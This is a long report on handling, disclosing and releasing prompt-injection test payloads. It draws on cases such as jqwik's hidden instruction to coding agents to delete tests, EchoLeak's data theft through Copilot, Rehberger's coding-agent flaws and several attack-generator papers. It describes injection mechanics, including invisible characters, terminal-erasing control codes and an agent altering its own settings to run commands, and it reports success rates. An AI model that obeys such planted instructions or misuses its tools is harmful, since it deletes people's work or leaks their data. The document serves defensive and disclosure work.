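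A retest that mirrors the original test is harder to set up for a language model than for most software. It needs the payload's exact text, the same detector and the same application settings. It also needs the payload's original success rate, which determines how many tries to make. If the payload worked once in five tries, the chance that an unrepaired assistant resists it *n* times in a row is 0.8 to the power *n*. That chance is about 33% for five tries, so five clean tries are weak evidence of a repair, but it falls to about 4% for 14. A payload that works one time in ten needs 29 clean tries to get below 5%.

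Too much secrecy can also make payloads less secure, because engineers who have to wait a week for access will ask a tester to paste the payload into a chat message, where it has no label, reader list or deletion date. A company can avoid some of this by letting engineers start a retest without seeing the payloads. The test system fetches the payloads from the annex, runs them and returns the number of successes for each reference number. This is enough to confirm a repair but seldom enough to design one, so at least one engineer on each repair still needs to read the annex. The test system must also keep the payloads out of its build log, or every developer will be able to read them.

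### Stored payloads and AI assistants

A stored payload can act on any AI assistant that reads it, including the defender's own, whereas a stolen password list does nothing until somebody uses it. Companies increasingly let assistants sort tickets, summarise reports and repair code, so a payload in a ticket may well reach one.

PortSwigger, which makes tools for testing websites, describes a related case in *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*. Some scanners use a language model to read a site's pages and decide what to test next. An attacker leaves an instruction in stored content, such as a blog comment. When the scanner reads the comment, the model follows the instruction and calls a tool or sends a request that the attacker wanted. It might delete a user, or read a page that only administrators can see and post the contents in a public form. The damage can be severe because such scanners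 often run inside the company's network with a logged-in account.

A payload can reach a model through a ticket's description instead of a comment. Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, a review of published attacks on AI tools, lists GitHub issues and pasted bug reports among the ways malicious instructions reach a model. One attack it lists worked on Google's coding agent Jules through invisible characters, so a person could look at an issue, see nothing wrong and assign it to the agent.

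An assistant that reads a scan report in a ticket may obey a test instruction in it, even though the company's own tester wrote or chose that instruction and no attacker was involved. Usually the instruction is harmless, and the assistant will only repeat a test string or produce a useless summary. But a realistic test of an email assistant may include an instruction to forward a message to [TEST ADDRESS], and the assistant that reads the tickets may also be able to send email. Logs of real attacks are more dangerous because the attackers meant their instructions to do harm.

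Hit logs are also riskier than ordinary payload collections because the scan has already discarded the attacks that failed. If each of 12 logged payloads independently has a 2% chance of working on the company's ticket assistant, the chance that at least one works is about 22%. PortSwigger notes that several conflicting injections on one page can confuse a model, and that each works better in a separate place. An import that creates a ticket for each finding may accidentally separate them in this way.

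### The jqwik case

The clearest recent example of instructions reaching coding agents through ordinary technical output comes from jqwik, a library for testing Java programs. On 25 May 2026 its maintainer, Johannes Link, released version 1.10.0, which added a line of output telling AI agents to abandon their instructions and delete all the jqwik tests and code. Link opposes generative AI and added the line on purpose.

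Nesbitt (2026), in *Protestware for coding agents*, explains why developers were unlikely to notice the line. After printing it, the library sent control codes that erase it from an interactive terminal, so the people running the tests saw nothing. The codes do not erase the line when a program captures the output as text, so build logs and coding agents still received the full instruction. Nesbitt adds that security scanners look for things like network calls and file changes, and a program printing 68 plain characters would give them nothing to flag.

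A user found the line two days later in a build log. Accounts differ on whether Link had warned people. Nesbitt wrote on 28 May that the release notes discouraged use with coding agents. Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) reports that the notes originally left out the hidden behaviour and that Link added a mention of it after the complaints. Nesbitt may have read the edited version.

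The known damage is slight. *A Java library just tried to trick AI coding agents*, by Jacobs, gives no example of an agent that obeyed, though its headline claims the trick almost worked. Snyk describes the one documented encounter, in which the coding agent Claude Code flagged the instruction on the first test run, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. That doesn't show how other agents would behave, and if one did delete files, its owner might have no idea why.

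Link soon released version 1.10.1 with a milder instruction. According to the jqwik user guide, the instruction to agents is now not to use the library and to ignore its test results, and the terminal now shows it unless the user hides it. It still appears in every captured log. An agent that obeyed it would not delete anything, but would keep working without knowing which tests had failed.

The case also shows how reporting an injection can spread it. The user complained to jqwik and to the developers of Claude Code. Both reports included a sample of the output, and Crosley notes in *When the maintainer is the attacker* that the first reproduced the instruction word for word. A coding agent assigned to either report would have read the payload, even on a machine that had never run jqwik. The user had good reason to include the text, since the developers needed it to confirm the problem.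 Prompt-injection testers have the same reason to include a payload whenever they file a ticket, and they run the same risk of spreading it.

### Keeping payloads away from assistants with tools

The most dependable remedy is to store payloads where assistants can't read them. Tickets and summaries contain only reference numbers, and the company excludes the annex from the search index that its assistants use. An assistant should never use the account of an employee who has access to the annex, because the assistant could then read it too.

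Encoding the payloads is a weaker measure. A team can store each text in Base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits, and have the test system decode it just before use. An assistant that comes across the string is then less likely to treat it as an instruction. But many models can read Base64, and scanners include encoded injections because they sometimes work. A helpful assistant might also decode the string to find out what it is. Encryption prevents this as long as the assistant doesn't have the key.

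Sometimes a team wants a model to read the annex, for example to group hundreds of hits by technique. That model should have no tools, no network access and no memory that carries over to other work, so that a successful injection can at worst produce a bad answer. A person should check the answer before it goes anywhere else, because it may repeat a payload that a second assistant with tools might read.

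PortSwigger advises companies to assume that an attacker can take over the model's reasoning, and to limit the damage that would cause. It recommends using separate accounts with only the permissions needed for the current test, and having the application, never the model, enforce access checks. Snyk similarly advises preventing coding agents from writing files while they install libraries or run tests. These limits also help with payloads that a team doesn't know it has, such as an attack recorded in an old conversation log.

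Testers can reduce the harm by giving payloads harmless goals. Ramon Batllet, the user who reported the jqwik line, objected that it called for the most destructive action possible and that the harm would fall on the person whose work disappeared. For most tests, it is enough to have the assistant repeat a random string. If a test has to show that an assistant can send email or delete a record, the payload should name a test address or a record that exists only in the test system.

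### A handling plan for 12 hits

Suppose a company scans its email assistant with garak, collecting five replies per prompt. The scan produces 12 hits from 12 different payloads, so each worked once in five tries. One reply contains a live access key. The company could handle the results as follows.

| When | What to do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Name the annex readers, set a deletion date, choose a new random test string and decide which outside services may receive data | Test lead |
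| Day 1 | Move the scan files to the encrypted annex and remove them from the scanning machine | Tester |
| Day 1 | Change the leaked key and replace it in the annex with [REMOVED KEY] | Application owner and tester |
| Day 1 | Search tickets, chat and build logs for the test string and delete stray copies | Tester |
| Day 2 | Check the hits by hand and number them. In this example, ten are real and two are detector errors | Tester |
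| Day 2 | Send out the summary, marked TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and open tickets that contain only reference numbers | Head of security |
| Day 2 | Give two engineers access to the annex, also TLP:AMBER+STRICT but with a list of named readers | Test lead |
| After the repair | Run each of the ten payloads at least 14 times, then try reworded versions | Tester and engineers |
| 30 days after a clean retest | Move payloads worth keeping to the library, without the replies or the target's name. Delete the annex and its backups | Test lead |
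| Three years later | Delete the summary, unless a contract or law requires it for longer | Head of security |

The 30 days and three years are only examples. If the retest fails, the annex stays until one succeeds.

The test lead can check once a week for signs that people, or programs, are breaking the plan:

- The test string turns up in a chat channel, a ticket or a build log.
- The access log shows a reader who isn't on the list, a large download, or an AI assistant's account.
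- The scanning machine has contacted a hosted service that the plan rules out.
- Engineers close tickets without a retest, or keep asking testers for payloads in private messages. Either suggests that the reader list is too short.
- An assistant's summary of a ticket contains the test string, or the assistant takes an action nobody requested.
- The deletion date has passed and the annex still opens.

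If a payload has left the annex, the team should make the repair sooner than planned and, until it is finished, remove the assistant's access to any tool the payload could make it misuse. Deleting the stray copy isn't enough, because someone may already have read or saved it.

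## Reporting a working injection to the vendor

A tester who finds a working injection in another company's product normally follows coordinated disclosure. Researchers and software companies developed this procedure for defects that can be reproduced every time, affect one company's product and are fixed in a numbered release. A prompt injection may work one time in five, affect several companies' products, and still work after the fix if it is slightly reworded.

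### Deciding who can repair it

The fault may lie in the model, in the application around it or in a tool the application calls, and these often belong to different companies. In August 2025, the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger published almost daily reports on AI products, which covered several kinds of fault. In *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace the Red, he showed that injected text could make this coding assistant change its own settings, after which it ran commands without asking the user. Microsoft could stop the assistant from changing its settings even if the model still sometimes obeyed injected text. The flaw is catalogued like other software flaws, as CVE-2025-53773, and the GCVE database lists Visual Studio 2022 as vulnerable from version 17.14.0 until 17.14.12.

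Another of Rehberger's reports concerned an Anthropic program that gives models access to files. According to Willison, the program checked folder paths incorrectly, which is a programming mistake unrelated to how a model reads text.

Sometimes either of two companies could address a vulnerability. For example, some models obey instructions written in invisible characters. The model's developer could train it to ignore these instructions, or the application's developer could delete the characters before the model reads the text. Rehberger notes in *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* that the coding assistants Amp and Amazon Q Developer deal with the problem in the application, while many others remain vulnerable.

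A tester can narrow down the source of the problem by trying the payload on the same model without the application, and then on a second application built on that model. If it works in all of them, the tester should report it to the model's developer. The application's developer should almost always get a report too, because that developer decides what a hijacked model can do.

### Finding a channel

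Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% mentioned AI problems. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection, 10 accepted reports of it, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaks and 9 of 9 for unauthorised access to data.

Seven vendors excluded AI problems on the grounds that they were expected behaviour, and eight excluded problems with no demonstrated security effect. These numbers are small, but they are some reason to describe an injection by its result. "A stranger's email can make your assistant send out the user's files" describes a data-access flaw, while "Your assistant obeys instructions in emails" may strike the reader as expected behaviour.

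The largest developers treat injections and jailbreaks differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reviews the rules for jailbreaks. The table combines their accounts and adds Meta's reproducibility rule from Piao and colleagues.

| Vendor | Security flaws, including injection | Jailbreaks |
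|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programme on the HackerOne platform | Private programme for weapons of mass destruction, and an open one for cyberattacks |
| Google | Accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack | Feedback buttons in the product |
| OpenAI | Programme on the Bugcrowd platform | Private programme for weapons of mass destruction, and a form for harmful content |
| Meta | Accepts ordinary security flaws, but excluded AI problems that nobody could consistently reproduce (2025) | Out of scope |
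| SpaceXAI | Accepts ordinary security flaws | Out of scope, with an email address for "model issues" |

These rules change often. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. A tester should therefore read the vendor's own page on the day they report the injection and keep a copy, especially of any promise about payment, publication or legal protection.

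### Sending a minimal reproduction

A good report lets a stranger repeat the failure with as little material as possible. According to Longpre and colleagues, developers need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, because the same model may behave differently on a website and inside another company's product. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name. Hosted products often show no version number, so the tester should also record the exact time of each attempt and the account used, which lets the vendor find the conversation in its logs.

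The report also needs the number of attempts and successes. Otherwise an engineer who sees a few failures may close it as impossible to reproduce. A note such as "It worked in 4 of 20 attempts, so please try at least 14 times" prevents this. A retest of a payload with that success rate needs 14 tries.

Shortening a payload also takes many trials, because an injection works only some of the time. To shorten an input that crashes ordinary software, a tester deletes part of it and checks whether the program still crashes. Deleting a sentence from an injection may only lower its success rate from, say, 60% to 40%, and a tester would need about 100 tries of each version for a good chance of detecting that difference. Removing only the parts that obviously don't matter is usually enough.

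The payload should have a harmless goal and act only on accounts the tester owns. Its exact text should go in an encrypted attachment, because the vendor may use an AI assistant to sort reports, and the assistant could follow the injected instructions. A few vendors also want a suggested fix, and at least one asks reporters to say whether they used AI to write the report.

Finally, the tester should say whether the flaw is already public or soon will be. Recipients of these reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities. Of the organisations in the survey, only Google and CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates software disclosures, ask for it on their forms.

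### Agreeing an embargo

Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, uses a deadline that is common in ordinary software. It gives the vendor 90 days to write a patch and, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) explains, can add 30 days for others to apply and distribute it. The extra 30 days are of little use for a product that runs on the vendor's own servers, but they matter for a coding assistant that people download and for companies that have built products on the affected model.

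A publication date is harder to set when an injection works on several vendors' products. If the first vendor to fix the flaw publishes the details, it exposes the other vendors' customers. The tester should tell every affected vendor at about the same time and propose the same date to all of them. The tester should also check the terms of any reward programme before submitting, because a confidentiality agreement with one vendor may forbid warning the others.

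Vendors may also prefer never to publish. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, reports that researchers used one type of injection to steal access keys through coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. All three companies paid rewards, but none issued a CVE number or a public advisory. Companies that had installed these agents would have had no official warning to check their keys.

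### EchoLeak

The reporting of EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) followed the process for software vulnerabilities fairly closely. The company Aim Security found that an outsider could email an employee hidden instructions for the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could collect internal data and send it to the attacker without anyone clicking a link.

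Aim privately reported the Copilot vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*. Microsoft then completed the repair on its own servers, and customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, and Aim published its research the same day. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers.

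The case suited reporting to the vendor partly because Microsoft owned the assistant, the filters that failed to stop the attack, and the service that carried the data out. The attack also let a stranger read company files, so nobody could dismiss the result as odd chatbot behaviour. And it had to get past several specific safeguards, which Microsoft could strengthen without first solving prompt injection.

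Even so, a 90-day deadline would have been too short. Counted from any day in January, it would have fallen between 1 April and 1 May, when Microsoft had at best a first fix that proved incomplete. Aim waited until it considered all the risks removed. Reddy and Gujral conclude that this coordination prevented harm. That is plausible, but nobody can know whether an attacker would have found the flaw in the meantime.

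The two official severity scores for EchoLeak also differed. Microsoft gave it 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A tester who sets an embargo or a reward by the severity score should agree in advance on which score to use.

### Retesting the repair

Fixes for injections often have the same problem as Microsoft's April fix. A tester should first ask the vendor what it changed. If the vendor changed a filter or retrained the model, the tester has to try reworded versions of the payload as well as the original. If the vendor removed a permission, it is better to test whether the assistant can still perform the forbidden action by any route.

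Retraining a model is rarely enough on its own to stop prompt injection. GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested injections against the company's coding assistant with several models. According to The Stack, he found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant but said attackers could still reliably trick it.

With ordinary software, a tester can install the old and new versions side by side and confirm that the attack works only on the old one, but a hosted assistant is available only in its current version. If the payload fails on a retest, the vendor may have repaired the flaw, or the assistant may have stopped reading the planted document. The tester can rule out the second explanation by putting an ordinary fact in the same document and asking the assistant about it. A second retest a few weeks later is also sensible, because a model update could bring the weakness back without notice.

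The date of a repair can be unclear too. ShadowLeak was a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which could read a user's email and browse the web. Researchers reported it in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August but did not acknowledge that it was resolved until September. Since no release number marks the change, a published report should say when the tester saw the attack work and when they saw it fail.

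Some injections fit a numbered catalogue entry. *CVE-2025-36730* (2025), published by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, ties an injection in the coding assistant Windsurf to version 1.10.7, one mode of operation and one model. This level of detail is worth copying because changing the model could change the result even if the application stayed the same.

### Rehberger's deadlines

Rehberger published his series on schedule, whether or not vendors had finished fixing the flaws. *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. His announcement of the series, *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), says he had first reported the flaws in every coding agent to its vendor. Some vendors fixed them within days, others ignored him for months, and a few stopped replying.

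| Post (August 2025) | Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | Cursor | CVE-2025-54132 |
| 5th | Amp | Repaired |
| 8th | Devin | Acknowledged the report of 6 April within days, then didn't answer questions about repairs |
| 11th | Claude Code | CVE-2025-55284 |
| 12th | GitHub Copilot | CVE-2025-53773, with a repaired version |
| 21st | Windsurf | Acknowledged the report of 30 May within days, then didn't answer questions about repairs |

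Rehberger published *AI Kill Chain in Action* 124 days after reporting to Cognition, which makes Devin. Windsurf's developers had about 12 weeks, slightly less than the usual 90 days, before he published *Hijacking Windsurf*. In that post he described the attack and suggested protections, but removed the payloads because the flaws were still unfixed.

That was a reasonable compromise. The post still names the tool that an attacker would make Windsurf misuse, which may be enough to write a new payload. But its users had no other way to learn that they should avoid opening untrusted code in Windsurf.

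One purpose of the series, according to its website, *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), was to expose unresponsive vendors and shorten the time they take to fix vulnerabilities. Windsurf's later history gives little sign that this worked. On 5 September Tenable (2025), a security company with its own report on Windsurf, suggested requiring the user's approval for the same tool that Rehberger had described two weeks earlier. Tenable was still asking for an update on 9 October, four days before its planned publication.

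Publishing a flaw can at least get the vendor to respond. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* describes a flaw in Cursor that did not involve prompt injection. Mindgard, a security company, reported it in December 2025 and published the details more than six months later. According to Mindgard, Cursor replied publicly only after that, and it described the problem as a responsibility shared with users.

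Willison, who reviewed the first half of Rehberger's series, thinks that most of the unrepaired flaws could not have been fixed without making the product much less useful. If so, a deadline has little effect, since no vendor will redesign a product in 90 days because of a planned blog post. This fits Kenna Security's finding that early exploit code did not speed up software repairs. The case for publishing after the deadline therefore depends mainly on what users can do with the warning. They can remove a permission or stop using the product. To do either, they need to know about the weakness but not the exact text of the injection.

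### The case against current jailbreak programmes

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, published their criticism of how developers handle jailbreak reports. Both have found and reported jailbreaks, so they know the process well but also stand to gain from better terms. They complain that many developers offer no reporting channel, that confidentiality agreements are too broad, and that developers grade the severity of findings themselves.

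The missing reporting channels are the least serious problem for injections. Security programmes exist to handle problems like an injection that steals another person's data, whereas a jailbreak often falls outside them because it involves only the user and the model. But a tester who reports an injection may still get no answer, as happened with Windsurf and Devin. Barton-Cooper also received only an automatic reply when he emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon.

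The complaint about confidentiality applies fully to an injection submitted under the same kind of agreement. Anthropic's private programme forbids participants from disclosing flaws without permission, even repaired ones, and OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, replies and findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Both programmes cover jailbreaks about weapons of mass destruction, so an injection tester would need to check the terms of the ordinary security programmes, which may differ.

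Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because a serious finding undermines a claim to have withstood outside testing. Gleave reports that developers have disputed the severity of FAR.AI's findings and set repair dates on their own. A public scoring system already exists for injections, though its rules leave room for judgment. In one case, EchoLeak, the vendor gave the higher score, so vendors don't always understate severity.

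Google rejects disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. It says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to explain a method or follow up a report. They also dispute that fixes must take a long time, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

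Google's argument is somewhat persuasive for injections, because no single fix will end them. But even if a vendor needs years to make a model more resistant, it may need only a day to filter one attack or remove a dangerous permission, once someone has reported the problem. Google seems to agree, since its own reward programme accepts reports of most kinds of prompt attack.

There is also a good case for confidentiality, because a researcher who publishes early may give attackers a working method, and an injection can stay dangerous even after the repair. Permanent secrecy for the injection's exact text is therefore easier to defend than for an ordinary exploit. This doesn't justify hiding which product was vulnerable, what an attacker could do, or how long the repair took. An injection report also seldom contains anything as dangerous as a weapon recipe. Once the tester has removed customers'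 data and live passwords, the payload is usually the only part that needs to stay secret for long.

Agreements that cover everything may also discourage reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a commenter in an online discussion of one of OpenAI's programmes, who said the subject was well within their interests but that signing was "a lot to ask". They add that many people who find jailbreaks simply post them on X.

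### Narrower agreements and a clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep full prompts and harmful replies confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed. Researchers could also warn governments and other affected developers. These terms are easy to apply to injections, and a tester can ask for them before signing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their severity rules, let an independent expert hear appeals, keep programmes open all year and share findings with one another.

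In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. It would check who reporters are, grade their findings, notify every affected developer under a single embargo, and afterwards help the reporters publish and get paid. It would also publish figures on how long repairs take. Someone reporting an injection that works on five products would negotiate once instead of five times. They model the proposal on CERT/CC, which has done similar work for software since 1988.

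FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool released on 1 July 2026, is the nearest thing to a clearing house so far. Its form has six required fields, with up to 30 for users who want to give more detail. The tool then produces a standard report that the user can download or send to chosen recipients, including the system CERT/CC uses to coordinate responses to software flaws. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC specialists review the report, contact affected companies if they think this is justified, and can issue CVE numbers and public notes.

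FLARE-AI was still a demonstration at its release. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, write that it could deliver reports to only a few organisations, so a tester should confirm that each vendor has received the report. Nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that storing reports of unrepaired flaws in one place would attract thieves. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not keeping a central store, but every recipient still holds a copy.

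After the US government reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities, Anthropic started a programme with more open terms for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other vendors and publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared severity scale for such jailbreaks. Neither the programme nor the scale covers injections as such. The programme's terms would suit injections well, but the scale would need changes, because the harm from an injection depends on the application's tools and data as much as on the model.

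### Legal protection for the tester

A safe harbour is a vendor's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of those that didn't. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called on developers to do more to protect outside researchers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain that existing promises may not be enough, because testing for jailbreaks can break a developer's usage rules, and a safe harbour attached to a security programme may not cover what the programme excludes.

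A single injection test may also involve a model from one company, an application from another and an email service from a third. A promise from the application's developer doesn't bind the other two companies. The tester should check all three companies' rules, use only test accounts and invented data, and get written permission where a rule is unclear.

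## Ways to release a payload collection

After reporting an injection to the vendor, a tester still has to decide what to release to everyone else. The options range from publishing the whole collection to publishing only success rates. In between, the tester can release the code without the payloads that worked, release payloads for some targets, wait before releasing anything, give copies only to people who apply, or let people use a generator without giving them a copy. Several recent projects have tried these options. Some study jailbreaks rather than injections, but the choice is the same.

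### Publishing everything

A full release lets other laboratories rerun every attack, check the judge's verdicts and use the payloads as regression tests, but attackers get the same material on the same day. Full release suits old payloads that free tools already include and that fail on current models.

The nearest recent case is PIMiner, a program that attacks AI agents with indirect injections. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes how it makes up to ten attempts at each task and turns what it learns into a library of strategy files. Each file contains an injection template, some examples, the models and tasks it suits, and when it fails. For a new task, the program picks up to three relevant files, and a language model uses them to write an injection. On 21 test tasks from the public injection competition, PIMiner succeeded 16 times against Gemini 2.5 Pro but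 only once against Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had used neither model to build the library.

Wang and colleagues attach no conditions to the code beyond a statement of its intended use. They argue that PIMiner's strategies come from attack methods already in the literature, so it should give attackers little additional help, but one of their own experiments suggests otherwise. They added the library to PAIR, an older attack program that starts from scratch on every task, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the injections. PAIR's success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14% to 52%. GPT-4o-mini is an easy target, and the gain might be smaller on a stronger model. But even if every method was already public, anyone who gets the library can skip finding out which ones work and where.

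### Releasing the code without the successful payloads

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that tries to get coding agents to write or run harmful code. It rewrites a request, sends it to the agent, checks whether the harm occurred, and tries again if it didn't. It saves successful attempts in a memory that it consults on later tasks. Guo, Xie and colleagues released code and data but restricted access to the full set of successful prompts and to the accumulated memory.

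*Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) made a similar division. The researchers released the code for their jailbreak method, Inpainting, after contacting the providers of public AI assistants, but they withheld the prompts it produced and redacted the examples in the paper. Inpainting uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, not only continue it. The researchers fix the harmful reply they want, and the model fills in a prompt that would plausibly lead to it. They made 100 such prompts for each of 100 harmful requests and sent them to GPT-5 with its reasoning set to the minimum. At least one prompt worked for 53 of the requests, compared with 13 for the best older method they tested.

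Outsiders can repeat either method but can't check the original results, and automatic judges make mistakes. Guo and colleagues checked the successes by hand in one of their tests, on requests to write malware, and agreed with the judge on 90.5% of them. A reader without the prompts and replies can't identify the other 9.5%. Their main test is more reliable because scripts inspect the machine on which the agent ran the code. Rerunning the method later on a hosted model may not settle a dispute either, because the company may have withdrawn that version.

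This option works well for other researchers, who mostly want the method and have the equipment to run it. It is much less useful to a small developer who has no graphics processors but could easily have run a file of finished payloads.

### Releasing payloads for some targets

Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained a small model called Slingshot to talk larger agents into using their tools in forbidden ways. Slingshot has no tools of its own, and an attack counts as a success only if the agent makes the forbidden tool call or reveals the protected data. The researchers limit full transcripts to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and withhold the strings that worked against commercial services.

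There is some logic in publishing transcripts of attacks on downloadable models without delay. Anyone can attack a downloaded model in private as often as they like, so a transcript saves an attacker little work. There is also less reason to wait for a fix, because no vendor can repair the copies people already have. A downloaded model stays the same, which makes the experiment easy to repeat. People who run products on those models may object, since the attack becomes public and their copies remain unrepaired.

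The main weakness of this option is that attacks that work on an open-weight model may also work on a closed one. Nellessen and Kachman trained their attacker, Slingshot, against a Qwen model and it succeeded 67.0% of the time on 41 difficult tasks. Without further training, it succeeded 57.8% of the time against the open-weight DeepSeek V3.1 and 56.0% against Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. The published DeepSeek transcripts may well contain texts that work on Gemini. Slingshot almost never succeeded against GPT-5 Nano and Claude 3 Haiku, so the open-weight transcripts probably pose little danger to those two.

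The withheld Gemini strings may also be less useful to attackers than they seem. An untrained model with no instructions on how to attack succeeded 40.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, just by pursuing the forbidden goal in conversation. The strings would therefore give an attacker an advantage of about 15 percentage points over someone who simply asked.

Before publishing, an owner can test whether the payloads for open-weight models also work on commercial models, and hold back any that do. The test takes little effort, and without it, dividing the payloads by target is mostly guesswork.

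### Delaying the release

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, study injections that stay dormant until a chosen event later in the conversation. They tested these injections on nine commercial agents, 30 times each. Between 43% and 83% of the attempts succeeded, depending on the agent, compared with at most 3% for a plain command.

The researchers had not finished notifying the vendors when the paper came out, so they withheld the dataset, the program that generates it and the details of each attack. They will not release the material until every affected vendor has received notice and had a "standard remediation window". The release statement gives no length for this window.

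Releasing the collection a fixed period after notifying vendors is better than waiting for every repair, which would let the slowest vendor decide when anyone else could study the problem. The nine products belong to eight companies. If each company had an 80% chance of finishing its repair within 90 days, independently of the others, there would be only a 17% chance that all eight finished in time. Announcing the release date in advance would be better still, because outsiders could plan around it and would notice if it passed without a release.

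Szczepaniak and colleagues also measured what defenders lose before the release. They tested three existing detectors at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents, and none caught more than 52.7% of the dormant injections. In a live test with no detector, the attacks succeeded 34.3% of the time. When the researchers retrained two of the detectors on data from their generator, the success rate fell to about 8%. Until the release, other companies can't retrain their detectors this way unless they write their own examples.

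The paper explains the idea in full and describes how the generator works. The generator combines 32 sentence patterns, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 goals, which gives about 800,000 possible injections. The paper also prints samples of each part. A competent reader, including an attacker, could build a smaller version in a day or two. Delaying the release protects the finished dataset and the product-specific details but does little to keep the technique secret.

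### Releasing to vetted applicants

After the delay, Szczepaniak and colleagues plan to share the generator, a dataset of 896 matched pairs of attacks, and the records of their test runs with "vetted researchers" who ask. The same terms apply to DeFuse, their detector. Restricting a detector can make sense because an attacker with a copy could reword an injection until the detector missed it. The researchers say they haven't tested DeFuse against this kind of attack.

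In their ethics statement, Guo and colleagues restrict access to RedCodeAgent's successful prompts but don't explain how to request them, who vets the requests, or what an applicant has to show. The researchers presumably do the vetting themselves, and they may have no good way to check a stranger's identity. When a student who wrote the paper graduates, requests may go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

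A university or company email address is the easiest thing to check, but it's a poor guide to who can be trusted. Requiring one would shut out independent researchers such as Rehberger, whose reports led to fixes in several coding agents, and would not have stopped the HackerOne employee who resold other people's bug reports.

The owner can more usefully ask what the applicant will do with the material. Neither someone who maintains a detector nor someone who doubts a reported success rate needs the whole collection. The first needs training examples, without the names of the products the attacks worked on, and the second needs a random sample of transcripts, including failures. The owner can also ask who else will have access, where the files will be stored and when they will be deleted. The answers don't prove that an applicant is honest, but they help the owner limit what a dishonest one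 can get.

A few written rules would make access by request fairer and easier to check. The collection's owner could publish the criteria, have two people decide on each request, promise an answer within a set time, and report each year how many people applied and how many were refused. The criteria should apply to rivals too, because a company that sells an injection defence has a reason to delay answering a competitor.

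Restricted release harms reproducibility less than permanent secrecy does, as long as someone answers requests for access. It suits new, reusable material that a fairly small number of defenders could use, such as a strong generator or a set of written strategies.

### Keeping the generator on a server

Promptfoo takes this approach with its server-only plugins, such as the one for indirect injection. Users get attacks tailored to their application but no copy of the system that generates them. The reason may be as much commercial as protective, since Promptfoo also sells the on-premises version.

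The operator of a server can revoke a misbehaving user's access, which is impossible once files have been handed out. The operator can also require an account, limit the number of attacks per day, look for suspicious targets and replace the generator when models change.

That last ability makes scans hard to compare over time unless users save the payloads from one scan and rerun them in the next.

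But an attacker could save the payloads too, and get around the restriction by requesting attacks for many invented applications and building a library from the replies. A program like PIMiner, which extracts strategies from successful attacks, could then work out much of the method. Daily limits would slow this down, though an attacker could open several accounts.

If the operator of a hosted generator also grades the replies, someone who broke into its server could get the equivalent of many companies' hit logs at once, a risk that a downloadable tool doesn't create. Hosting therefore makes sense for an organisation with a security team and a steady income, but a university group whose grant ends in 18 months would do better to choose another release method.

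### Publishing aggregate results only

Szczepaniak and colleagues have so far published success rates for the nine commercial agents, but no working payload against any of them. These rates help buyers compare products and can put pressure on vendors. However, buyers can't use them to check whether an update has fixed the problem, and a vendor that disputes them has no public evidence to cite.

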